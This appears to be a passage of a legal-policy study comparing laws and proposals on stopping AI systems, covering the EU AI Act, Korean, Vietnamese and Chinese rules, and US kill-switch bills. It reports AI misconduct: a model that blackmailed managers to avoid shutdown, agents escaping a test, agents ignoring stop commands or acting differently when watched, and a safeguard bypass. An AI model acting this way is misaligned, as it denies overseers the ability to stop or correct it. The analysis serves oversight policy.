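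The US aviation regulator immediately grounded the aircraft in March 2019, but let those already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing". It lifted the order in November 2020, but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again. Among other changes, the revised software compares readings from two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly.

These cases justify letting a machine overrule people only within narrow limits that engineers have set and tested in advance. A recruitment system could reasonably refuse anyone's command to delete records that the employer must keep by law. That would be a fixed limit like the one on an Airbus. An agent that ignores the stop button because it judges the recruiter to be mistaken is not applying such a limit, and the recruiter may have pressed the button because the agent's judgement is poor.

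### What carries over to AI agents

The successful rules mostly share two conditions. The control reaches the process by a path separate from the software running it, and people know what state the machine should end up in. An emergency stop cuts the motor's power whatever the machine's program is doing. A trading firm's kill function removes its orders from the exchange, and the 2016 EU rules for trading venues gave exchanges their own kill function, which a firm could ask them to use if its systems failed.

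An agent's developers can often provide a separate way to stop it. Cancelling its password or holding its outgoing mail works much like cutting power to a motor, and a tester can measure how long it takes. But software makes it harder to keep the stop mechanism separate. In 2017 investigators found malware called Triton in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Attackers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers that were supposed to shut the plant down, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown. An agent that could change its own permissions would likewise have access to the controls meant to stop it.

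Perez questions how far the older rules apply to AI. Each was developed for one technology in one domain, which made regulation possible, whereas AI is used across many domains. Regulators also wrote many of them after disasters, from which they learned what to require. This is a good argument against a single stopping time for all high-risk AI. It is less persuasive for particular uses, because a recruitment agent does a fairly narrow job and its vendor can list most of what it interacts with.

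Some provisions could carry over to AI agents with little change. A standard could require that only a designated person restart a stopped agent, that no other program automatically take over its work, and that stopping the agent also stop connected services that would otherwise continue the harm. Drafters could set separate time limits for each kind of use.

A safe state is harder to define for an agent that does many kinds of tasks. A car can usually pull over, and a trading firm can cancel its orders and then deal with what it owns. But an assistant that books travel and edits payroll may, when stopped, need to keep a reservation in one case and withhold a payment in the other. Its provider would have to define a safe state for each task, or limit the assistant to tasks with a defined safe state.

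## How other AI laws treat stopping and human review

The rules on steering wheels and emergency stops apply to the machine itself, while many laws on automated decisions only give people the right to have a human review a decision. A company can usually comply with such a law without changing or stopping its system. Other AI laws do provide for stopping, but most of them cover stopping a service or a sale, and very few require anyone to build a system that can be stopped.

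### Rules that ask for a person to review a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them significantly. One of the regulation's examples is online recruitment without human involvement. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read the article as requiring a person to sign off each decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way for a person to stop the system.

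A recruiter can provide the required human review without any help from the software. The tool prints a ranking, and the recruiter reads it alongside the CVs and decides. If the employer uses an agent that emails rejections, it has to make the agent wait for approval, but it can do so by withholding the password to the mail account. The employer would then comply even if the agent ignored every stop command.

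In some cases Article 22 allows fully automated decisions, for example with the person's explicit consent. The person can then obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. This human review also happens outside the system. For example, someone in personnel can read a rejected applicant's complaint and invite them to an interview while the agent continues to reject other applicants.

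In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. An employer whose recruiters always follow a hiring tool's score may therefore not have human review at all. The remedy is for recruiters to exercise their own judgement, which again places no requirement on the tool.

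Colorado's SB 26-189, a 2026 act on automated decisions about matters such as jobs and loans, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Perez, it lets consumers request meaningful human review and reconsideration after an adverse outcome, "to the extent commercially reasonable". This review follows the decision, so the act does not require human approval beforehand. It also has no provision for halting the system.

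Review can depend on the system in one respect, since it is pointless if the agent rejects the reinstated applicant again overnight. The employer has to prevent that, but it can do so by taking the applicant out of the system and handling the application by hand.

Perez considers review the right design for individual cases, since someone who was refused a loan wants a new decision rather than a halt to the model. Halting matters when the system repeats the same mistake, which is also when Colorado's right to human review is weakest. If an agent wrongly rejects 400 applicants in a morning and each requests a review that takes fifteen minutes, the employer can argue that 100 hours of work isn't commercially reasonable.

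Requiring a recruiter to approve each rejection before it was sent would have protected those applicants better than a stop button. But a recruiter who approves 400 rejections in four hours has 36 seconds for each. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, so the employer would need more recruiters or a slower agent.

### Forty instruments, seven with a binding stop

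Perez surveyed forty instruments to find out which AI rules require anyone to stop anything. They are national, regional and international texts written mainly to govern AI, along with technical standards and companies' own frameworks. Perez left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only ban an output, such as intimate deepfakes. The list isn't meant to be complete. Several large jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, India, Canada and Australia, had no binding AI statute as of July 2026.

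Seven of the forty instruments contain a provision for a halt: the EU AI Act, two Korean acts, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. A provision counted if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required the system to include the capacity to halt.

Only three of the seven laws (the EU's, Vietnam's and the older of the Korean acts) target a system in operation. The others target a service or its use. Under California's act, for example, if a customer alters a licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke the customer's licence within 96 hours of finding out. The customer must stop using the system, but it keeps running for everyone else.

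Perez finds a binding stop requirement in seven of forty instruments, which makes such requirements seem rarer than they are. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots, and another twelve are international texts, standards and company frameworks, nearly all of them voluntary. Seven of the remaining fifteen, almost half, have a binding stop requirement. Perez's count is generous, though, because it includes California's licence rule, which is really about labelling.

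Article 14 of the AI Act is the only binding provision in the survey that requires the ability to stop a system to be built into its design. The other six instruments either assume that a company can stop what an official tells it to stop, or leave open whether it can.

### Korea

Korea has had a rule on emergency shutdown since 2020, in Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The article gives different legal force to the power, the duty and the capacity:

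- The head of any central government agency may request an emergency shutdown if it is necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies".
- A company that receives the request, whether it develops, uses or provides the technology, must comply unless it has good cause not to.
- The science minister may publish minimum protection measures, including measures for emergency shutdown, but can only recommend that companies adopt them.

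A Korean company may therefore have a duty to shut down a system even though it never had a duty to make shutdown possible. If it ignored the recommendation, it might argue that it had good cause because it could not stop the system. That argument would be weak if the company could have switched off its own server, but stronger if it were a vendor whose agent runs on other companies' machines.

Perez doubts that the rule would work in an emergency, because it spreads the power across the whole central government without a dedicated body to use it. Spreading the power has some merit, since a health ministry may be the first to hear of a dangerous hospital system. But an official who has never stopped an AI system would need to know whom to call and what to ask for.

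The trigger is better than most because it doesn't depend on the company admitting a fault. It would cover a waterworks controller about to burst a main, but not the recruitment agent, whose mistakes deprive people of jobs without endangering their lives or bodies.

Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since 22 January 2026, requires operators to manage risks and be set up to detect and deal with safety accidents. Providers of "high-impact" AI must also assign people to oversee it. After an investigation, the science minister can order an operator to "cease or correct" a violation. A provider that had assigned nobody could therefore have to withdraw its service until it assigned someone.

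If the provider had assigned a competent overseer but the stop button didn't work, it would be harder to say which duty the provider had breached, because the act never requires a shutdown capability. It mentions the older act's emergency shutdown only once, in a provision on funding research into how to implement that shutdown. One could still argue that nobody can respond to an accident if the stop button doesn't work.

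### Vietnam

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence took effect on 1 March 2026, and Perez considers it the national law that most completely assigns responsibility for stopping AI systems. Under Article 12, if a system has a serious incident, its developer and provider must promptly "rectify, temporarily suspend, or recall" it and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help remedy it. State agencies can require a suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary", without waiting for the company to fail first.

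The law lets agencies order a halt and requires developers to carry one out. It doesn't separately require developers to build in the ability to halt, although a developer without it will struggle to suspend its system promptly. Because the law uses the word "rectify", a developer could patch the agent after an incident while it keeps running, unless an agency orders a suspension.

Article 35 gives systems that were already running when the law took effect 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. During that period, the authority can have such a system suspended or shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm. Under Article 12, it can do this to a newer system only after a serious incident. The authority can therefore act earlier against an old system than against a new one until the last transition period ends in September 2027.

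Vietnam's law also requires less of organisations that use AI systems than EU law does. A Vietnamese employer has to report a serious incident and cooperate, while an EU employer will have to suspend its use of the system as soon as it has reason to suspect a risk.

### China

China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI are mainly about controlling information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, report it, and make corrections through measures "such as model optimization training". Regulators can order a provider to suspend the service if it refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Perez concludes that none of the Chinese provisions addresses whether a running system can be interrupted.

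China's measures probably require a provider to do more than delete each illegal text as it appears, since they also expect a change that affects later outputs. Article 14 of the EU AI Act lets an overseer reverse an output in a particular situation, but it doesn't clearly require a change to later outputs. The Chinese rule covers only illegal content, however, and mentions retraining only as an example of what a provider may do.

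The 2026 measures on human-like interactive services, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop the service, and keep the relevant records. If a provider breaks the rules and refuses to make corrections, regulators can order it to stop the service and fine it up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if people's lives or health were harmed. Providers must also plan in advance for how to end a service securely.

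Article 19 of these measures requires a provider to stop the service promptly when a user asks to exit. Perez doesn't count it because the service keeps running for everyone else. That makes sense in a survey of how to stop systems, but Article 19 may be the Chinese provision most relevant to whether a system must respond to a person, since the provider breaks the rule if the chatbot keeps talking after the user asks to exit.

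### American proposals for a shutdown

Twelve states passed the thirteen American chatbot laws within eighteen months. The laws require an operator to disclose that the user is talking to a machine and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Georgia, Connecticut and Washington also forbid statements designed to discourage a user from taking a break. None of the laws requires the operator to end a conversation.

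California's PAUSE Act, which did not become law, would have required a chatbot to stay silent after a second credible sign of a crisis within 72 hours, until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange. This is a rare example of a review rule that an operator can't satisfy unless the system pauses, because the pause comes before the review.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", which meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and every derivative they controlled. Some operators of computing clusters would have needed a similar capability. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

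SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, but it would not have given a public authority the power to order one. Even a full shutdown would have covered only the developer's own systems, so the recruitment agent's 150 queued rejections would still have gone out.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July, combines a capacity with a power. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the technology down. If a "covered incident" occurred, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The bill covers four kinds of incident:

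- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill is among the legal texts that come closest to requiring that a system not act against its controls. It makes resistance a reason to report and to intervene, but it doesn't forbid a company from offering a model inclined to resist.

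It is more thorough about what follows an order. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters and operating records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then have to verify this through an audit, an inspection or another forensic review. The EU's chain of notifications has no general verification step. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would count as refused if the department did not respond within five days.

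*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. It also exempts technical defects that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company whose shutdown failed in an emergency because of a bug might therefore avoid the penalty of up to $20 million a day by fixing the bug in that time.

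The bill covers only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, from companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It would not normally apply to a recruitment vendor, but it could apply to the company that developed the vendor's model. The power to suspend one pattern of use would then be valuable, because the model company could cut off a faulty recruitment agent without cutting off its other customers.

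Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill might not have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents in July. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the escape began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Even if the test no longer applied once the agents were on the open internet, the bill would still cover only technology that a company offers to others. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the escape, which makes the gap less surprising.

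At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, it lapses and someone has to reintroduce it.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which has also stalled, would require a kill switch in advanced models and let the company decide when to use it. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no AI bill to advance. Kennedy asked the Senate to approve his bill without a vote on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over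 superintelligence risks*, 2026).

The AI Act's phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" offers one way to limit an open-ended mandate. Closing the window may be enough to stop a program that only advises a doctor, but a stop control seems a modest requirement for one that dispenses drugs.

### Reporting an incident without stopping it

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have both been enacted, though the current version of the New York act applies only from 1 January 2027. Both require developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents. These include a model using "deceptive techniques" to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within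 24 hours.

So both states recognise that a system may work against its controls, which Article 14 never mentions. But Perez notes that neither act authorises anyone to interrupt the model or specifies what the recipient of a report should do with it. California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services and New York's to an office in the Department of Financial Services. A report may still lead to the model being stopped if it prompts the developer to act or gives a court or another agency the evidence it needs.

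Congress could change these rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including incident reporting, as the bill was introduced. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws but let the federal government block unsafe models.

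### A stop without a stop law

Even without any of these powers, the US government has already caused two AI models to be withdrawn. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. A version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, went only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that suspended access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

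According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated bypass of the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. The government has never published the directive. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Access returned in stages and was general again on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the bypass.

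The episode shows that a company can quickly halt a leading model running on servers it controls. The same order would have had little effect on a model that people had already downloaded. The episode also did not test whether a model would accept correction, because Anthropic cut off access without needing the models to comply.

Export control was poorly suited to stopping an AI system. The directive restricted who could use the models, and they went offline for Americans too only because Anthropic couldn't tell users apart. A company that checked its users' nationality could have obeyed the directive and kept the models available to Americans. The restart was better than the stop in one respect, because it followed a repair of the fault the government had identified. Most AI laws have no rule on when a stopped system may resume.

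The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have authorised this stop. A user tricking a model into dropping its safeguards doesn't clearly fit any of the bill's four kinds of incident, and there was no large-scale harm. The bill would provide reasons, verification and an appeal, but probably not in a case like this one. Unless Congress also limited the use of export controls, officials could still use those older, less accountable powers instead.

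### The rules side by side

In the table, "capacity" means a duty to be able to stop an AI system, "halt" means a duty to stop it, and "order" means a public authority's power to require a stop.

| Rule | Addressee | Demand | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation that makes the decision | Human involvement in the decision, or review on request | A significant automated decision about a person |
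| Colorado SB 26-189 (from January 2027) | Company that uses the system | Human review, if commercially reasonable | An adverse outcome and a request |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | Provider | Capacity | None; covers high-risk systems generally |
| Korea, Informatization Act, Article 60(3) | Developer, user or provider | Order and halt | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea, AI Framework Act, Article 40(3) | AI business operator | Order to end or correct a violation | A violation found by investigation |
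| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developer and provider | Halt or repair; order | A serious incident |
| Vietnam, Article 35 (transitional) | Operator of an older system | Order | The authority's finding of a risk of serious harm |
| China, 2023 measures | Provider | Halt of illegal content, with correction; order to suspend the service | Discovery of the content; for the order, refusal to correct or serious circumstances |
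| China, 2026 measures | Provider | Halt or limit on the service; order | A major security threat; for the order, refusal to correct or serious circumstances |
| China, 2026 measures, Article 19 | Provider | Halt for one user | The user's request to exit |
| California AI Transparency Act | Provider and its licensee | End of the licence and of the licensee's use | Loss of the system's ability to mark AI content |
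| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | Report | A critical safety incident |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developer; some computing clusters | Capacity | None; covered the most powerful models |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Large AI company | Capacity; order and halt | None for the capacity; a covered incident for the order |
| US export-control directive, June 2026 | Anthropic | End of foreign nationals' access | A demonstrated bypass of safeguards |

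## What applies to general-purpose models

Most AI agents run on a general-purpose model that another company trained. Article 14 puts no duty on that company as the maker of the model, because it applies only to high-risk AI systems. The model itself falls under Chapter V of the Act.

Article 14 can still affect a general-purpose model indirectly. The model company may sell a system of its own, such as an office assistant, that counts as high-risk. Or another firm may build a high-risk system on the model. That firm is then responsible for how the whole system responds to the person overseeing it, including responses that come from the model.

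### When a general-purpose assistant is high-risk

Whether a system falls under one of the Act's listed uses depends on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. An assistant that can do almost any office task has no single purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* describes it as unsettled whether a provider could avoid the high-risk rules just by stating a harmless purpose.

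The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system as high-risk if the provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's other materials promote a high-risk use. For example, an assistant would be high-risk if the provider's terms forbid using it for hiring decisions but the provider's website shows it ranking CVs.

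The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the draft, linked systems are also assessed as a whole, including agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore couldn't escape the rules by selling the CV reader and the email sender separately. Having a recruiter approve the results wouldn't change the classification either.

The draft arguably stretches the word "intended". The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose, and the draft seems to count some of these as intended. But the Act's definition of intended purpose covers sales materials, and a company that advertises an assistant for every office task has in effect advertised it for hiring. This defence of the draft is weaker if the company never made such a broad claim and only failed to mention hiring.

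The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to be public as of early December. The guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

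If the draft stands, a model company can avoid Article 14 by excluding high-risk uses from all its materials. Responsibility then moves to whoever uses its assistant for hiring anyway, because under Article 25(1)(c) a firm becomes a system's provider if it changes the intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. An employer that connects an ordinary office assistant to its mail account and has it reject applicants could therefore have to meet Article 14 and carry out the conformity assessment itself.

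### What the model company owes the new provider

A firm that takes on the provider's role needs information from the companies whose technology it uses. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July amendment strengthened two relevant rules in Article 25. Article 53 contains another relevant rule.

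| Rule | When it applies | What the new provider gets | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 25(2) | A firm takes over the provider's role for somebody else's AI system | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing | The original provider clearly ruled out turning the system into a high-risk one |
| Article 25(4) | A supplier's system, model, tool or service is part of a high-risk system | The information, access and help that a written agreement specifies | Free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models |
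| Article 53(1)(b) | A firm intends to build a general-purpose model into an AI system | Enough information to understand the model and comply with the Act | Open-source models without systemic risk |

Article 25(2) would be the most useful of these for the employer with the office assistant. "Failure modes" should include a known tendency to work around a stop command, and testing access would let the employer check for it. But a model company that clearly rules out high-risk uses avoids this duty too. It is fair not to make a company support a use it has forbidden, but the employer is then responsible for a system it may be unable to examine.

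Article 25(2) also doesn't help a vendor that builds its agent on a bare model, because it applies only to someone who takes over an existing system. A vendor that connects its own program to a model company's servers has created a new system. *Regulating AI Agents* says the provision partly solves the problem that model companies can't foresee every risk in the agents built on their models, but it doesn't cover the many agents that start from a bare model.

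These vendors have to rely on the written agreement under Article 25(4). The European Union added AI models to that paragraph in July 2026, which removes any doubt that the agreement must cover them. But a six-person vendor that accepts a large model company's standard terms has little bargaining power to demand test results. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, which could usefully include a clause on how the model behaves when someone interrupts it.

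The paragraph is harder to apply to free models. Read literally, it requires a company that publishes a general-purpose model for anyone to download to have a written agreement with every high-risk provider that uses the model, including providers the company doesn't know about. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may explain how this is supposed to work.

### Whether a vendor can learn how the model reacts

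The European Commission's *Article 53* requires a model company to give firms building on its model information about the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Recital 101* explains that these firms need to understand the model well to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, size and architecture, licence, training data and how it can interact with outside software. The list has no entry for how the model reacts to correction or for evaluation results. The model company must record those results in a separate file, which it gives to the AI Office and national authorities on request.

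A vendor could still argue that it is entitled to more than the minimum. The information it gets from the model company must enable it to comply with its obligations under the Act, which for a recruitment vendor include Article 14. If the model company knows from its own tests that the model sometimes schedules new runs after a halt, it arguably breaches Article 53 by leaving this out. The company may protect its trade secrets, but it could describe the behaviour without revealing how it trained the model.

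This argument fails if the company has never tested the model's reaction, because Article 53 requires the company to pass on only the information it already has. The vendor would then have to rely on stop tests of its own agent.

Changing the model's reaction is harder than measuring it. The vendor can write instructions or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the vendor's own examples. According to the European Commission, a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only in exceptional cases. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, traces the test to Commission guidance of July 2025. As a rule of thumb under that guidance, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of agents obeying a stop command would use far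 less.

The law therefore lets the vendor try to train the model to accept halts, but the vendor couldn't be sure the training had worked in every situation. Fine-tuning could also make the model more inclined to avoid halts, for example if the vendor rewarded it for filling vacancies quickly. The model company's assessment would cover only the original model, and the vendor wouldn't count as the provider of the modified one. The vendor must still test the whole system if the agent is high-risk, but otherwise perhaps nobody has to check what the fine-tuning did.

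### Models with systemic risk

The Act sets extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, these are models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, or that the Commission has designated. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour
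- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track, document and report serious incidents
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, more than two years before Article 14 first applies. None of them explicitly covers stopping or correcting a model. A risk is systemic only if it comes from the model's advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Ignoring a stop command wouldn't meet that test if it happened in one recruitment agent, but it might if the fault were in a model behind ten thousand agents.

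The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its chapter on safety and security. Every company following the chapter must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes.

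This is close to the definition of accepting correction, and it concerns the model itself. *Regulating AI Agents* describes how the assessment works. The company must test the model in ways that bring out its capabilities, including as part of an agent that uses tools and pursues a goal over many steps. It also models scenarios and estimates the possible harm, and independent evaluators play a key role. The company then compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and assess it again.

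Under Commitment 4 of the chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies set the acceptance criteria themselves. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes it as progress that companies must do this beforehand, in measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, because this leaves less room for last-minute decisions. But if tiers were based only on capability, an obedient model and an equally capable resistant one would fall into the same tier. The chapter allows companies to consider the model's tendencies when defining tiers but doesn't require it.

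### Acceptable risk and acceptance of correction

Article 55 and the Code require the company to keep the risk acceptable, and a model that sometimes resists correction can meet that standard. Neither requires the model to accept correction.

Suppose a vendor's recruitment agent runs on a model that ignores one in ten commands to stop before finishing its task. The model's developer can still switch the model off on its own servers and retrain it, so people haven't lost the ability to direct, modify or shut it down. The developer could reasonably conclude that the systemic risk is acceptable. The vendor's agent would still fail Article 14 unless the vendor added a control that worked even when the model ignored a stop command.

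The rules are more demanding for a model that could copy itself to other computers and hide there. If such a model also resisted shutdown, a company would probably have to do something about the risk before it could call it acceptable. The company could either train the model to behave differently or leave its tendencies alone and rely on containment and restricted access.

Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks as well as assess them, so a company that found such a risk and released the model unchanged would breach the Act even if its report was excellent.

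It is less clear how far the duty covers models before release. Article 55 refers to risks from a model's development, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 were running on a model that was still being tested. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) indicates that the exemption for models a company builds into its own systems for purely internal use doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

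The Code is voluntary. A page titled *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice* reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing it in July 2025 and that Meta refused. Meta's models are still subject to Article 55, so Meta has to show by other means that it complies. The recitals of the July 2026 amendment state that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which contradicts the claim in *Regulating AI Agents* that following the Code gives one. Companies may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Commission can disagree that they comply without first rebutting a presumption.

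### The power to have a model withdrawn

Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It could therefore build a test agent on the model and interrupt it, without relying on the company's own results.

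If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, the European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request measures that reduce it. The Commission may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

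Oddly, the Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation, but a request for withdrawal just has to be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission would probably still need strong evidence to justify a withdrawal, since courts expect the most drastic measures to be proportionate. Before requesting a measure, it may hold a structured dialogue with the company and make any commitments the company offers binding. Such a commitment could require the model to accept correction, for example by obliging the company to retrain it until it passes an agreed interruption test.

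The Commission's power to have a model withdrawn comes from a law designed for AI, unlike the US export-control directive of June 2026. But withdrawal doesn't make a model accept correction, and it affects every firm that builds on the model. If the Commission had a model withdrawn because it resisted interruption when used in agents, a translation service that used the same model would stop working too.

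### What the developers promise

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test for and how they respond. They also publish documents describing how their models should behave. The law does not require every developer to have either kind of document, although companies that sign the Code commit to having a framework.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the wording of the Code. Its September 2025 version covers models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lists undermining safeguards as a research category, which means OpenAI has committed to studying it but, unlike with biological weapons, hasn't set fixed thresholds for it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models'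 capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. It was free to do so because no law required the commitment.

The behaviour documents are more directly about correction. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude not to undermine its principals' ability to adjust, retrain or shut down their AI systems. Claude may object openly but should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. The principals include Anthropic and the businesses and users that Claude works for, so this could cover a vendor and its recruiter. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation and places the model's conduct under human oversight.

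Both documents go further than the AI Act, since they describe a model that does not work against the people correcting it. But they state the developers' aims, which a vendor can't enforce. The vendor could ask the model company to repeat the promise in the written agreement under Article 25(4), which would make it a contractual duty. A careful model company would probably agree to report test results but refuse to guarantee behaviour.

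In an experiment that Anthropic reported in June 2025, Claude worked in a simulated company with access to its emails and a broad goal, such as promoting American industry. When the emails showed that managers planned to shut it down, Claude reasoned that it couldn't pursue the goal offline and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. The experiment shows that a company can train a model carefully and still get resistance nobody wanted, but it predates the constitution and the current models, so it doesn't show how they would behave. *Regulating AI Agents*, which recounts the experiment, also cites research suggesting that agents may follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently when they don't.

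Anthropic has also published reports on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. The first, from 2025, rated the risk of serious harm as very low but not negligible. This is useful evidence about whether the risk is acceptable, which the Code also addresses. A vendor needs different evidence, such as how often the model obeyed stop commands in the middle of a task. Signatories of the Code must publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, but these may not include such a figure. The requirement, as quoted by AI Frontiers, covers only "high-level descriptions" of the results.

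### Whether the law should set a duty for models

The best argument for a model-level duty is that most agents will never come under Article 14. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies recruitment agents as high-risk, but generally not coding, sales or research agents. The law may therefore not require an overseer or a stop function even for a coding agent that can change live software. A rule for models would cover all of these agents.

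Efficiency is another reason for such a duty. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that some risks are best handled in the model, because otherwise every firm building on it has to add overlapping safeguards. Its examples are models that reproduce sensitive training data or generate prohibited content, but a tendency to evade interruption seems to fit too. If a thousand vendors use one model, it makes little sense for each to discover the same tendency separately, and only the model company can look for its cause in the training.

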